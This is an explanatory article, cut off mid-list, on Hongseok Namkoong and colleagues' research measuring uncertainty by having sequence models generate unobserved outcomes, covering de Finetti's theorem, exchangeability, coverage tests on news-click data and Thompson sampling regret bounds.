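# Hongseok Namkoong's work on uncertainty as missing data: sequence models that generate unseen outcomes

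## Treating uncertainty as outcomes not yet seen

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that measures how far an estimate or prediction may be wrong. Researchers usually assume that a hidden quantity governs the data, such as the true share of readers who would click on a news article, and keep a probability distribution over it. Since 2024, Hongseok Namkoong and his co-authors have developed a different method. They use a model to generate the outcomes that nobody has observed yet, repeat this many times, and measure uncertainty by how much the generated versions vary. The model is a sequence model, which gives the probability of the next outcome based on the outcomes so far. Large language models (LLMs) are sequence models of text.

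Namkoong joined Columbia Business School in 2020, after doctoral work at Stanford on distributional robustness, the study of models that keep working when new data differ from the training data. In December 2024 he wrote on his website that improving AI safety and capabilities "hinges on comprehension of uncertainty". At a Northwestern University seminar in autumn 2025, he argued that AI agents constantly face situations on which they have little data, so they need to identify where they are uncertain and gather information to reduce that uncertainty. He cited OpenAI's Deep Research as a system that fell short, since by OpenAI's own account it often conveyed its uncertainty inaccurately. He proposed to "frame uncertainty as stemming from unknown future outcomes".

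Six papers make up most of this line of work. The missing-data view comes from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, in which Tiffany Cai, Namkoong, Daniel Russo and Kelly Zhang apply it to choosing among actions. They posted the first version in May 2024 and the third in February 2025. Ye and Namkoong (2024) connected the idea to classical Bayesian statistics in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*.

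Three conference papers followed in 2025. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method for choosing actions to cases where each user has different features. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines which model designs suit the method and corrects an earlier claim by the group about this. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, including Richard Zemel, 2025) adapts the method to questions and answers in ordinary language. The sixth paper, *Data-Driven Stochastic Modeling Using Autoregressive Sequence Models* (Daksh Mittal, Shunri Zheng, Jing Dong and Namkoong, 2025), applies related methods to queues in service systems such as call centres and hospitals. In December 2025, Namkoong's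 curriculum vitae (2025) still listed the two 2024 papers and the queueing paper as under review.

### Two coins with the same odds

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, and no amount of data removes it. Mittal and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coins. One is fair. The other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows whether that side is heads or tails, and both are equally likely.

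Both coins have a one-half chance of heads on the next toss, but their chances differ over several tosses. The chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the fixed coin. For ten heads in a row, it is 1/1,024 for the fair coin and still 1/2 for the fixed one. One toss of the fixed coin shows how every later toss will land, while even a thousand tosses of the fair coin don't help predict the next one. The uncertainty about the fair coin is therefore entirely aleatoric, and the uncertainty about the fixed coin is entirely epistemic.

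A prediction of the next outcome alone, however accurate, therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. The difference lies in the joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of whole sequences. Mittal and colleagues call a measurement based only on the next outcome one-step inference, and one based on a long generated sequence multi-step inference. An agent that relies on one-step inference cannot identify which coin is worth trying.

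### From hidden parameters to missing outcomes

Cai and colleagues compare the classical approach with their own using the example of a news site that wants to know how popular a newly released article will be. In both approaches, the site starts with prior information Z, which here is the headline.

The classical approach starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution, based on the headline, over the latent parameter, here the article's true click rate. A likelihood gives the probability of each reader's response at a given click rate. Bayes' rule combines the prior and likelihood with the observed clicks to produce a posterior, the updated distribution over the click rate. To measure uncertainty about any quantity that depends on the click rate, the analyst draws many values from the posterior and computes the quantity for each.

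This works well when the latent parameter is a single number. It becomes hard when the prior has to account for a headline or a patient's notes, or when the parameter is something like a student's proficiency in mathematics. Nobody observes proficiency, so we can't directly compare one model of it with another. In the slides for a 2025 lecture, *Interactive decision-making via autoregressive generation*, Namkoong objects that it is "hard to check whether your unicorn is better than mine".

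The missing-data recipe replaces the click rate with something that the site could in principle record, namely the average response if all n readers saw the article. After t readers, the only thing standing between the site and that average is the n − t responses it has not seen. The procedure is as follows:

1. From the headline and the responses so far, compute the sequence model's probability that the next reader clicks.
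2. Sample a response with that probability, and add it to the sequence as though it were real.
3. Continue in the same way until all n places are full, then compute the average over real and generated responses together.
4. Discard the generated responses, return to the real ones, and repeat.

Steps 1 to 3 are autoregressive generation, and each pass through them yields one value of the average. The spread of these values over many passes is the uncertainty. When a real response arrives, the site adds it to the model's context and runs the procedure again, without separately updating a posterior.

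The justification is the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into a product of next-outcome probabilities:

p(yₜ₊₁, …, yₙ | Z, y₁, …, yₜ) = p(yₜ₊₁ | Z, y₁, …, yₜ) × p(yₜ₊₂ | Z, y₁, …, yₜ₊₁) × ⋯ × p(yₙ | Z, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Sampling from the factors on the right, one after another, is equivalent to sampling from the joint distribution on the left. If the model's probabilities are correct, the generated responses have the same distribution as the real missing ones, given the data the site has so far. The same is true of the average, or any other quantity computed from the completed sequence, so each pass gives a valid posterior sample, meaning one random draw of that quantity from its distribution given that data.

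The argument depends on step 2, which adds each generated toss to the context. With the fixed coin, once a generated head is in the context, every later toss in that pass is also a head. About half the passes end with an average of 1 and half with an average of 0. With the fair coin, the generated tosses keep varying, and every long pass ends with an average near 1/2.

Cai and colleagues write that both recipes need substantial probabilistic modelling, and they do not present theirs as a way of avoiding assumptions. Their recipe puts the modelling into the sequence model, which changes how one can test it. The modeller can hold back some responses, which are ordinary data, and check how well the sequence model predicts them.

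### A worked example

Suppose an article's click rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its first two readers click but the third does not, giving the sequence 1, 1, 0. Under this uniform prior, the probability that the next reader clicks is (1 + clicks so far) / (2 + readers so far), or 3/5.

If the model generates a click as the fourth response, which happens with probability 3/5, the probability that the fifth reader clicks rises to 4/6. If it generates no click, which happens with probability 2/5, that probability falls to 3/6. The average is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, the same as before the fourth response was generated. This is called the martingale property, and it means that a model's prediction does not change on average when it conditions on its own next sample. Generated data contain no information about the real article, so they should not raise or lower the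 prediction on average.

Within a single pass, though, the prediction changes. If the next three generated responses are all clicks, the probability goes to 4/6, 5/7 and 6/8; if none is, it goes to 3/6, 3/7 and 3/8. Each new response shifts the prediction less as the sequence grows, and the average response settles on a long-run value that differs from pass to pass. Across many passes, these long-run averages have mean 0.6 and variance 0.04, and 95% of them fall between about 0.19 and 0.93. Bayes' rule gives the same distribution for the click rate after the responses 1, 1, 0.

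The next response has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.04 is epistemic, and the other 0.20 is noise that would remain even if the click rate were known exactly. The average of m generated responses has variance 0.04 + 0.20/m, which is 0.24 for one response, 0.06 for ten and 0.0404 for five hundred. As the sequence gets longer, the noise term shrinks toward zero and the epistemic term stays the same. Mittal and colleagues derive the same split for outcomes that follow a bell curve, where the variance of the next outcome is the sum of an epistemic term and a noise term, and the variance of a long generated average approaches the epistemic term.

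To capture epistemic uncertainty, the model has to add each generated response to the context before generating the next. Independent draws of the next outcome average away the epistemic uncertainty along with the noise. If one drew a great many versions of the fourth response, all from the same three real ones, their average would be 0.6 every time, with no spread. The result would be the same for an article with 180 clicks from 300 readers, even though its click rate is far less uncertain (the epistemic variance there is about 0.0008).

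### What de Finetti's theorem adds

In the example the long generated averages matched the posterior for the click rate, although the generation steps never mentioned a click rate. A theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explains why. It concerns exchangeable sequences, those whose joint probability does not change when one reorders the items. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, the theorem states, there is a latent parameter θ with a distribution μ such that, for every n,

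P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ P(y₁ | θ) × P(y₂ | θ) × ⋯ × P(yₙ | θ) μ(dθ)

The data behave as if someone had first drawn θ at random and then drawn each outcome independently from the distribution that θ specifies. The assumption concerns only observable outcomes, and the prior and the likelihood follow from it.

De Finetti, and later Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, showed that the infinite sequence of outcomes determines θ. For a coin, θ is the long-run share of heads. Anyone who saw all the outcomes would know θ, so uncertainty about θ is the same as uncertainty about the unseen outcomes, and generating the rest of the sequence draws θ from its posterior. Ye and Namkoong use this equivalence to argue that next-outcome probabilities are enough to define a complete Bayesian model.

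The conclusion of de Finetti's theorem can fail when an exchangeable sequence is finite. If someone draws both balls from an urn holding one red and one black, red-then-black and black-then-red are equally likely, so the pair is exchangeable. Yet no hidden parameter makes the two balls independent draws from the same distribution, because the second always has the other colour.

The finite version in Cai and colleagues needs neither exchangeability nor a latent parameter, because their quantity of interest is a function of n outcomes and the chain rule applies to any joint distribution over them. It therefore covers the urn, where a correct model gives black a probability of 1 once a red ball is in the context, and an article whose appeal fades during the day. (Their later guarantees for choosing actions do assume exchangeable data, though not an exchangeable model.) With a small n, however,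 the spread also contains noise. The average of ten tosses of a coin known to be fair has variance 0.025 before the tosses. Seeing the ten tosses would remove that uncertainty, so it counts as missing data, but it is not uncertainty about what the coin is like. The two kinds of uncertainty coincide only when the sequence is long.

### An old idea with new tools

Ye and Namkoong call their central observation "decidedly classical" and attribute it to de Finetti, whose insight Namkoong dates to the 1920s. Cai and colleagues also say the ideas behind their recipe are not new, and regard the focus on a finite set of outcomes as the unusual part.

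It draws on several later traditions. Donald Rubin treated causal inference as a problem of missing outcomes, the ones that would have followed from treatments not given. He also developed multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills the gaps in a dataset several times and compares the results. Philip Dawid argued in 1984 for basing statistics on forecasts of observable data. In 2023, Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker obtained posterior distributions by simulating future observations from a predictive rule, and Ye and Namkoong adapt that procedure to sequence models. Cai and colleagues name a 2024 paper by Ian Osband and colleagues as a particular inspiration because it used the error in predicting sequences to evaluate a model's epistemic uncertainty. They also cite earlier work by Osband and colleagues for the contrast between the two coins.

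The idea is old, but statisticians mostly kept to latent parameters because writing down a joint distribution over long sequences of observations by hand is very hard. Those who tried it relied on simple formulas for the next outcome. In his lecture slides, Namkoong notes that Rubin and the statistician Seymour Geisser held a similar view in the 1970s but found it "too burdensome to be worthwhile". He dates the end of this difficulty to around 2018, when neural networks became good at learning such joint distributions from data.

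## Training the sequence model and checking its uncertainty

Generating missing outcomes gives a sound measure of uncertainty only if the sequence model's probabilities are accurate. Cai and colleagues list four ways to get such a model: prompt an LLM with the headline and the responses so far, add examples of past articles to that prompt, fine-tune an existing model on past articles, or train a new model on them from scratch. In their experiments, they train on past data.

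### Learning from past articles

For each past article, the site needs the headline and the full sequence of reader responses. New articles have to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a batch of past articles at random.
2. For each article, take the recorded sequence, or make a new one of the same length by drawing from the recorded responses at random, with replacement.
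3. Go through the sequence from left to right. At each place, compute the probability that the model gives to the response that actually occurred, based on the headline and the earlier responses.
4. Take the negative logarithm of each probability and add them up. This total is the log loss. Adjust the model's weights slightly to reduce it.

The resampling in step 2, called the bootstrap, produces extra training sequences. Because the draws come in random order, it also makes the model less likely to rely on their order.

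Cai and colleagues try two model designs for headlines. Both start with DistilBERT, a small language model that turns the headline into a list of numbers, and training adjusts DistilBERT along with the rest of the model. In the Beta-Bernoulli design, a network converts those numbers into two positive quantities, α and β, and a fixed formula does the updating:

probability of a click = (α + clicks so far) / (α + β + readers so far)

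With α = β = 1, this is the rule in the worked example above. Other values reflect the click rate that the headline suggests and how strongly it suggests it. If α = 2 and β = 8, the first prediction is 0.20, and one click raises it to 0.27. If α = 20 and β = 80, the first prediction is also 0.20, but one click raises it only to 0.21.

The flexible design has no such formula. Its network takes the headline's share of clicks so far and a measure of how many readers have responded, and learns from the data how to combine them.

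### Why log loss favours correct updating

Under the uniform prior from the worked example, the correct probability that the second reader clicks is 2/3 if the first one did. A model that gives 2/3 has an average loss of 0.637 nats on the second response (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The loss rises to 0.693 if the model ignores the first click and stays at 1/2, and to 0.838 if it updates too much and gives 0.9.

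Adding up the loss over the whole sequence also distinguishes the two coins. Over ten tosses of the fixed coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss has a total loss of 6.93 nats. A model that starts at 1/2 and then gives the observed side a probability of 1 has a total loss of 0.69 nats.

The general result follows from the chain rule, because the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. Writing p* for the true distribution and p̂ for the model, Cai and colleagues obtain

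loss(p̂) − loss(p*) = average over Z of KL( p*(y₁, …, yₙ | Z) ‖ p̂(y₁, …, yₙ | Z) )

The left side is the excess log loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. So when the excess loss is low, the generated sequences, and any averages computed from them, have nearly the right distribution. For example, if the excess is 0.02 nats over the whole sequence, the model's probability for any event, such as an average above one half, is off by at most 0.1 on average across headlines.

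On real data, nobody knows the loss of the true distribution, so held-out data can show which of two models has the lower excess loss, but not how far the better one is from the true distribution.

### Incomplete and selected records

The training procedure assumes that every past article has all n responses. Where some are missing, Cai and colleagues suggest filling them in by bootstrap resampling, separately for each article.

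This treats the observed share of clicks as the article's true click rate, which is risky when the record is short. An article with two clicks from three readers would enter the training data with a rate of about 2/3, although three responses are consistent with a wide range of rates. A model trained on many such records would overestimate how much click rates differ between articles and update too strongly on the first few responses.

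An earlier recommendation system can distort the records further. If it dropped an article after the first three readers ignored it, resampling would turn that record into a long sequence with no clicks. If it showed sports articles only to sports fans, the recorded click rate would be that of fans, and resampling could not recover the rate among other readers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that past selection policies may confound the data, and leave the method's robustness to this problem for future work.

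### The group's changing view of exchangeability

Ye and Namkoong wanted the model itself to be exchangeable, because their theory relies on de Finetti's theorem. Transformers, the neural networks behind most LLMs, usually receive information about each item's position, so changing the order of the data can change their predictions. Ye and Namkoong compared three remedies:

- **Data augmentation** shuffles the examples during training.
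- **A regularizer** adds a penalty to the loss when the model's prediction for the next outcome differs from its prediction for the one after that, averaged over what might come in between. This targets the martingale property directly.
- **A special attention mask** changes which items the network can use when it processes each item. Ye and Namkoong combined the mask with the removal of position information and called the result the Exchangeable Transformer.

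They tested these models on Bayesian linear regression, where each outcome is a weighted sum of inputs plus noise and the weights are hidden. The exact posterior is known in this case, so they could measure each model's distance from it. The Exchangeable Transformer did best with 0.2 million parameters, compared with 9 million for the version of GPT-2 (an older OpenAI language model) they tested. It also predicted well on sequences longer than the eight-example ones it was trained on.

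The model needed longer training sequences when there were more input variables. With one input variable, the KL divergence from the exact posterior was 0.083 after training on sequences of length 8. With eight, it was 6.187 at the same length, and training on sequences of length 128 reduced it to 0.187. The comparison with GPT-2 doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because the two models also differed in size and input format. Removing the position information from GPT-2 was enough to give a strong baseline.

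A year later, Mittal and colleagues, again including Namkoong, showed that masks of this kind do not guarantee exchangeability. The masks make a prediction independent of the order of the outcomes in the context. Every exchangeable model has this property, but a model can have it and still violate the martingale property, which exchangeability requires. Ye and Namkoong had treated order-independence and exchangeability as equivalent when they wrote that a one-layer transformer is exchangeable because its attention does not depend on order.

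Mittal and colleagues give a counterexample with three outcomes, each 0 or 1. The first two, y₁ and y₂, are independent, and each is 0 with probability 1/3. The model gives the third a probability of (y₁ + y₂)/2 of being 0, which doesn't depend on the order of the first two.

Now suppose the first outcome is 1. The model's probability that the next outcome is 0 is 1/3. If the model first generates that outcome and then predicts the third, there are two cases:

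- With probability 2/3 it generates a 1, and the probability of 0 becomes (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
- With probability 1/3 it generates a 0, and the probability of 0 becomes (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. The probability of 0 has risen from 1/3 to 5/6 on average, although the model has received no new data. (If the first outcome is 0, the average stays at 1/3, so a test that tried only that case would miss the problem.)

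Mittal and colleagues list Ye and Namkoong's 2024 design among those that cannot guarantee exchangeability. Ye and Namkoong's theorems about generated sequences still hold because they assume the martingale property, but the mask does not ensure that a model has this property.

Mittal and colleagues also compared an order-invariant mask with the ordinary causal mask, which lets each item use only earlier items. Their data were noisy points on random smooth curves. The two masks performed about equally on sequences up to the training length, but the causal mask did about 10% better on longer sequences. It was also up to 20% more efficient to train.

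The causal mask also makes generation take much less computation. A new outcome leaves the network's computations for earlier items unchanged, so they can be stored and reused, and generating T outcomes takes on the order of T² operations. Under the order-invariant mask, every new outcome changes the computations for all the earlier ones, so generation takes on the order of T³ operations. The difference matters because the method generates hundreds of outcomes in each of many passes.

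In their July 2026 revision, Cai and colleagues no longer rely on the model's architecture for a guarantee. The learned model has "only to predict well". They assume exchangeability only for the real outcomes, and they need it because an agent that chooses its own actions may not reveal outcomes in the left-to-right order used in training.

This position is consistent with the counterexample. If the real data are exchangeable, a model with zero excess loss is exchangeable too, and one with low excess loss can violate exchangeability only slightly on typical sequences. The flexible network in Cai and colleagues is order-invariant, since it receives only the share of clicks and the number of readers. But its design does not enforce the martingale property, so any coherence it has comes from training.

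### Tests of language models

An LLM that is only prompted has had no such training on the task, so its excess loss could be large. Researchers outside the group have tested whether LLMs satisfy the martingale property without it.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a company testing a headache drug on 100 patients. Halfway through the trial, the company asks an LLM to generate the remaining 50 results. Generating some of them should not shift the model's average prediction for the rest. In three experiments with simple, known distributions, they found violations of this condition in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Predictions drifted in longer generated sequences, though short ones met the condition. They call this drift "introspective hallucinations", since a model changes its predictions by querying itself.

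Those models are now several generations old, and later work has qualified the result. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) argues that transformers can learn to predict in a Bayesian way, but that this depends on the training environment. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that an LLM's total log loss can still stay close to that of a Bayesian model if the KL divergence between their predictions is small. This argument is close to Cai and colleagues' position, but it does not establish whether the divergence is small for a given LLM and task.

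Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, bound the aleatoric and epistemic parts of an LLM's uncertainty without generating long sequences. They add one invented question to the context, usually a variation on the real one, and have the LLM generate possible answers to it. If the model is Bayesian, the uncertainty that remains about the real question, averaged over those answers, is an upper limit on the aleatoric part. Subtracting this average from the total uncertainty gives a lower limit on the epistemic part.

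Their method needs both properties that Mittal and colleagues separated. To reduce order effects, they shuffle the context several times and average the predictions. To approximate the martingale property, they discard any invented question that shifts the average prediction too far. They concede that this filter is necessary but doesn't guarantee Bayesian behaviour, and that the Bayesian assumption fails over long generated sequences. In four of six dataset pairings, their measure of epistemic uncertainty was better than total uncertainty at detecting questions from an unfamiliar dataset.

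Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a different pattern on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context, and computed the exact probability of each option at every step. On a test of everyday reasoning, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five independently drawn answers reduced the drift without lowering accuracy, as did fine-tuning with a penalty for violating the martingale property. The tasks differ too much from those of Falck and colleagues for the two results to establish a safe length for generated sequences. Kim and colleagues also note that a settled average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

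A model's uncertainty can be wrong even if the model passes every such test. For example, a model that gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss satisfies the martingale property, but it implies no epistemic uncertainty about the fixed coin. Detecting this kind of error requires comparing the model's uncertainty with real outcomes.

### Coverage on new actions and articles

Cai and colleagues made this comparison by measuring coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. A 90% interval has nominal coverage if it contains the true value nine times in ten. For each new action, they generated 250 posterior samples of the average outcome from the prior information alone and used the samples' quantiles to form intervals.

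The models were trained on 2,500 synthetic actions and first tested on 1,000 others. Each action's true click rate was either low or high, with equal probability, and two known numbers shifted the exact odds. The flexible network's intervals nearly matched the coverage and width of those from an ideal Bayesian method given the true prior and likelihood. The Beta-Bernoulli model had substantially worse coverage, because a single Beta distribution cannot reproduce two separate peaks. The results were similar when the models conditioned on some outcomes.

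The second test used MIND, a public Microsoft dataset of news articles and clicks. Cai and colleagues removed articles shown fewer than 100 times, which left 9,122 for training and 2,280 held out. To speed up learning, they shifted the click rates to centre on one half while keeping the articles in the same rank order. The headlines are real, but readers' responses are simulated from each article's fixed click rate, so the test doesn't cover articles whose appeal changes over time.

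All three versions of the method reached nominal coverage on the 2,280 held-out articles without any later adjustment. Two versions used the headline, and one used only a category such as politics or sports. Since all three had good coverage, the evidence that the text helped is that the headline versions had slightly narrower intervals. Cai and colleagues also used the held-out articles to choose training settings and decide when to stop training, so these articles were not a fully independent test.

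An ensemble of 50 neural networks did far worse. Ensembles are a standard way to measure uncertainty in deep learning. Researchers train several networks on resampled data and use the disagreement among them as the measure. Here each network predicted clicks from the headline, and all 50 shared one DistilBERT encoder to save computation.

Cai and colleagues believe the ensemble failed because it measures uncertainty about the average click rate of all articles with a given kind of headline, while the site needs the rate of one particular article. Suppose articles with similar headlines have click rates spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. With enough data, all 50 networks predict about 0.5, so their interval is narrow and misses a new article whose rate is 0.35. A sequence model trained on whole sequences from such articles generates sequences whose averages span the full range.

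A variant of the ensemble adds a fixed, random network to each member to make the members differ more. Cai and colleagues got approximately correct coverage by tuning the size of this addition. The variant still needs further training to account for new responses, whereas the sequence model only needs them added to its context.

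## Choosing actions by generating their outcomes

With a well-trained sequence model, the news site can measure how uncertain it is about each article, but it still has to decide which one to show the next reader. This is a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among several actions and sees only the outcome of the chosen one. The site can get clicks now by showing the article that looks best so far, or it can risk getting fewer to learn whether a less familiar article is better.

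Cai and colleagues describe the problem as a table with a row for each article and a column for each of T readers. Each cell contains the response that the reader would give to that article. If the site could see the whole table, it would show everyone the article with the highest average, but it sees only one cell per column. Their algorithm, Thompson sampling via autoregressive generation (TSAR), repeats these steps for each reader:

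1. Keep every real response so far in its cell.
2. Fill the rest of each article's row by autoregressive generation.
3. Average each completed row, and show the article with the highest average.
4. Record the reader's real response, and discard all the generated ones.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Step 3 does this automatically. If the model is correct, a completed table is a posterior sample of the real table, so the winning article is a posterior sample of the best article. An article with a 30% chance of being best wins in 30% of completed tables, so the site shows it with that probability. Each decision needs only one completed table, whereas measuring the spread takes many.

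Other bandit algorithms can use the same tables. Bayes-UCB, for example, completes the table many times, computes each article's average each time, and picks the article whose averages are highest at a chosen upper quantile.

### Two shortcuts that fail

Generating whole rows takes a lot of computation, which is a reason to generate less. Suppose the site has two articles, each with a uniform prior on its click rate. Article A has the responses 1, 1, 0 from the earlier worked example, and article B has none. The next reader would click on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.5. B still has a 40% chance of having the higher click rate, so Thompson sampling shows B about 40% of the time.

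One shortcut is to generate a single response for each article and show the article with the better response. With ties broken at random, the site shows B 45% of the time, which is nearly right at this stage. But suppose the site then collects thousands of responses, and they confirm that the rates are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Thompson sampling now almost never shows B, while the shortcut still shows it 45% of the time, because a single generated response is just as noisy as before. The site loses 0.045 clicks per reader on average for as long as it uses the shortcut.

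The other shortcut is to average 500 independent draws of each article's next response and compare the averages. These averages leave out the epistemic uncertainty, as in the earlier example, so the site shows B less than one time in a thousand. Unless A's record gets worse, the site will probably never show B often enough to reveal whether it is better.

Cai and colleagues tested both shortcuts on their synthetic articles, using the same trained model as TSAR. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best fixed action. Acting on one generated response made total regret grow linearly with time. Averaging independent draws amounted to always choosing the article with the highest predicted click rate, which did poorly in the long run. Several earlier papers proposed the one-response rule but tested it on problems with almost noiseless rewards, where a single outcome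 reveals nearly everything about an action.

The responses also have to be random samples. If the model always generated the more likely response, every pass for article A would contain only clicks, and the uncertainty would disappear.

Mittal and colleagues prove that one-step inference can produce linear regret even when there is nothing to learn. In their example, one action always gives zero reward, and the other gives a noisy reward with a known negative mean. The first action is always right, but one-step inference chooses the second whenever its single generated reward is positive. With a mean of −0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 1, this happens 31% of the time and adds about 0.15 to expected regret per period. Multi-step inference avoids the mistake because the average of a long enough generated sequence is negative.

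They also calculate how much worse one-step inference predicts a whole sequence. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, with equal epistemic and noise variance, their formula gives a gap of 2.3 nats over ten outcomes and 32 nats over a hundred.

Their bandit experiment had two actions with normally distributed rewards and a separate transformer for each action. Thompson sampling with 100 generated rewards per action had up to 60% less regret than with one generated reward per action, over 100 periods and averaged across 1,000 runs.

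Their other experiment was in active learning, which aims to improve a predictive model with as few labelled examples as possible. For each candidate example, they generated 20 sequences of 20 labels and averaged each sequence, then requested the real label for the example whose averages varied most. This reached the same accuracy as one-step inference with nearly 10 times fewer labels. However, they had made some groups of examples noisier than others, and one-step inference wastes labels on the noisy groups. The saving would probably be smaller if all groups were equally noisy.

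### A limit on regret

Cai and colleagues prove that TSAR's expected regret per period is at most

√( |A| log|A| / (2T) ) + √( (|A|/2) × excess log loss )

Here |A| is the number of actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The excess log loss covers one action's whole sequence of T outcomes. The result holds on average over new tasks from the same distribution as the training data.

The first term comes from an argument that Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy published in 2016. Thompson sampling tries an action only if it might be the best, so periods with a high expected loss also provide information about which action is best. The square of the expected loss in a period is at most |A|/2 times the information gained. The total information available is at most log|A| nats, the uncertainty when all actions are equally likely to be best. Combining these two bounds and averaging over T periods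 gives the first term.

For the second term, Cai and colleagues treat the sequence model as a simulator. If outcomes followed the model exactly, TSAR would be exact Thompson sampling and the first term would apply. The difference between the model's distribution of outcomes and the real one can raise expected regret by at most the square root of half the KL divergence between them.

This divergence does not depend on which articles the algorithm decides to show. The proof has three parts:

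- Given the same history, the algorithm chooses in the same way in both worlds, so its choices add nothing to the divergence.
- Each cell of the table is filled exactly once, so by the chain rule the total divergence is the sum of the cells' contributions.
- The real outcomes are exchangeable, so the third response to an article has the same distribution given the first two, no matter which readers gave them. Each row therefore contributes the same excess loss as in left-to-right training.

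The total is |A| times the excess log loss. Theorems in reinforcement learning usually multiply the prediction error by a factor because an agent's choices can lead it into situations that its training data rarely covered, but there is no such factor here.

The proof assumes that outcomes are exchangeable and that actions are independent. Two articles about the same football match would probably violate independence, since responses to one would help predict responses to the other. If the model is exactly right, the first term holds without either assumption.

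For 10 articles and 1,000 readers, the first term is 0.107 lost clicks per reader, or 107 in total. Showing articles at random would lose about 0.41 clicks per reader if click rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The second term is 0.071 for an excess loss of 0.001 nats, 0.224 for 0.01 nats and 1 for 0.2 nats. Regret cannot exceed 1, so at 0.2 nats the bound rules nothing out.

A small constant error is enough to reach that point, because the loss adds up over the sequence. A model that gives a click a probability of 0.51 when the correct value is 0.50 has an excess loss of only 0.0002 nats per response, but over 1,000 responses this comes to 0.2 nats. Yet such an error would rarely harm the site's choices much. The theorem is therefore a good reason to reduce offline loss, but is unlikely to give a useful estimate of regret for a real system.

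### When the model rules out a good article

The second term does not shrink as T grows. In many statistical problems, enough data eventually outweigh a wrong prior, but in a bandit problem the site gets data only on the articles it shows. If the model wrongly gives an article almost no chance of being best, the site hardly ever shows it and gets too few responses to correct the mistake.

Cai and colleagues illustrate this with two types of action, which here could be safe and risky articles. Safe articles have a click rate of 1/2. Risky articles are equally likely to have a rate of 3/4 or 1/4, but the model gives the higher rate a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of readers. With 10 articles, at least one of them safe, and 1,000 readers, the chance that TSAR ever shows a risky article is at most 1%. If one of the risky articles has a rate of 3/4, the site loses a quarter of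 a click on nearly every reader.

The model in this example is badly wrong, with an excess loss of up to about 3.1 nats at T = 1,000, and its prior gets worse as T grows. The example confirms that a mistake can last for a whole task, but not how much regret a small error causes. Cai and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight in all settings.

Complete training records would reveal the error in such a model, because half of the risky articles in them would have a rate to which the model assigns almost no probability. The error could go unnoticed if an earlier recommendation system had seldom shown risky articles.

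The same behaviour is useful when the model is right. An article with less than a 1/T chance of being best gets, on average, less than one showing in the whole task. Let S be the expected number of articles whose chance, based on the headline, is above 1/T. With a correct model, regret per period is then at most

(|A| − S)/T + √( S log|A| / (2T) )

For 100 articles and 1,000 readers, the bound without screening is 0.48. If the headlines leave only five plausible candidates, it falls to 0.20. A site with many new articles and few readers for each can't try them all, so it needs this kind of screening.

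### Regret on the news task

In the synthetic tests, TSAR with the flexible network had almost as little regret as Thompson sampling that used the true prior and likelihood. Cai and colleagues then ran it on the Microsoft news data. Each of 500 repetitions used 10 held-out articles, and the model generated 500 responses per article for each decision.

The versions that used headline text had the lowest regret of all the methods, but the best of them was only modestly better than ordinary Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, which uses neither the headline nor any past articles. This small gain is consistent with the coverage results, where headlines made the intervals only slightly narrower. Cai and colleagues think the dataset probably understates the value of text.

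Adding a neural network to a standard method did not help by itself. One baseline ran Thompson sampling on a linear model with normally distributed noise, using a neural network's features of the headline as inputs, and had poor regret.

### Readers with different features

TSAR looks for one article to show everyone. Zhang and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 paper extends the method to contextual bandits, where the agent sees some features of each user before choosing. The aim is now a good policy, a rule that assigns an action to each set of features. For each user, the algorithm generates the missing part of the table, including future users' features and the outcomes past users would have had under other actions. It then fits a policy to the completed table and applies it to the current user.

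The designer decides how to fit the policy, and can include constraints such as a budget or a fairness requirement. Regret compares the algorithm with the policy that the same procedure would produce from the complete real table. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is at most

√( |A| × H / (2T) ) + √( 2 × excess log loss )

H is the entropy, in nats, of the fitted policy's choices for the T users, given the prior information and the users' features. It is low when the article text makes most assignments of articles to users implausible. The loss here is summed over all actions, so for the same model the penalty is twice as large as in Cai and colleagues' bound.

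A simple policy class also limits H. With two actions, the choices for 500 users could follow any of 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns, and the first term would be 0.83. A linear rule based on five features can produce far fewer patterns, so the first term is at most 0.25. Zhang and colleagues state this kind of limit only for two actions. A richer class can contain a better policy, but the algorithm then has more to learn.

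The theorem assumes that:

- past outcomes do not affect which users arrive later;
- pairs of user features and outcomes are exchangeable over time;
- outcomes are independent across actions, given the prior information and user features;
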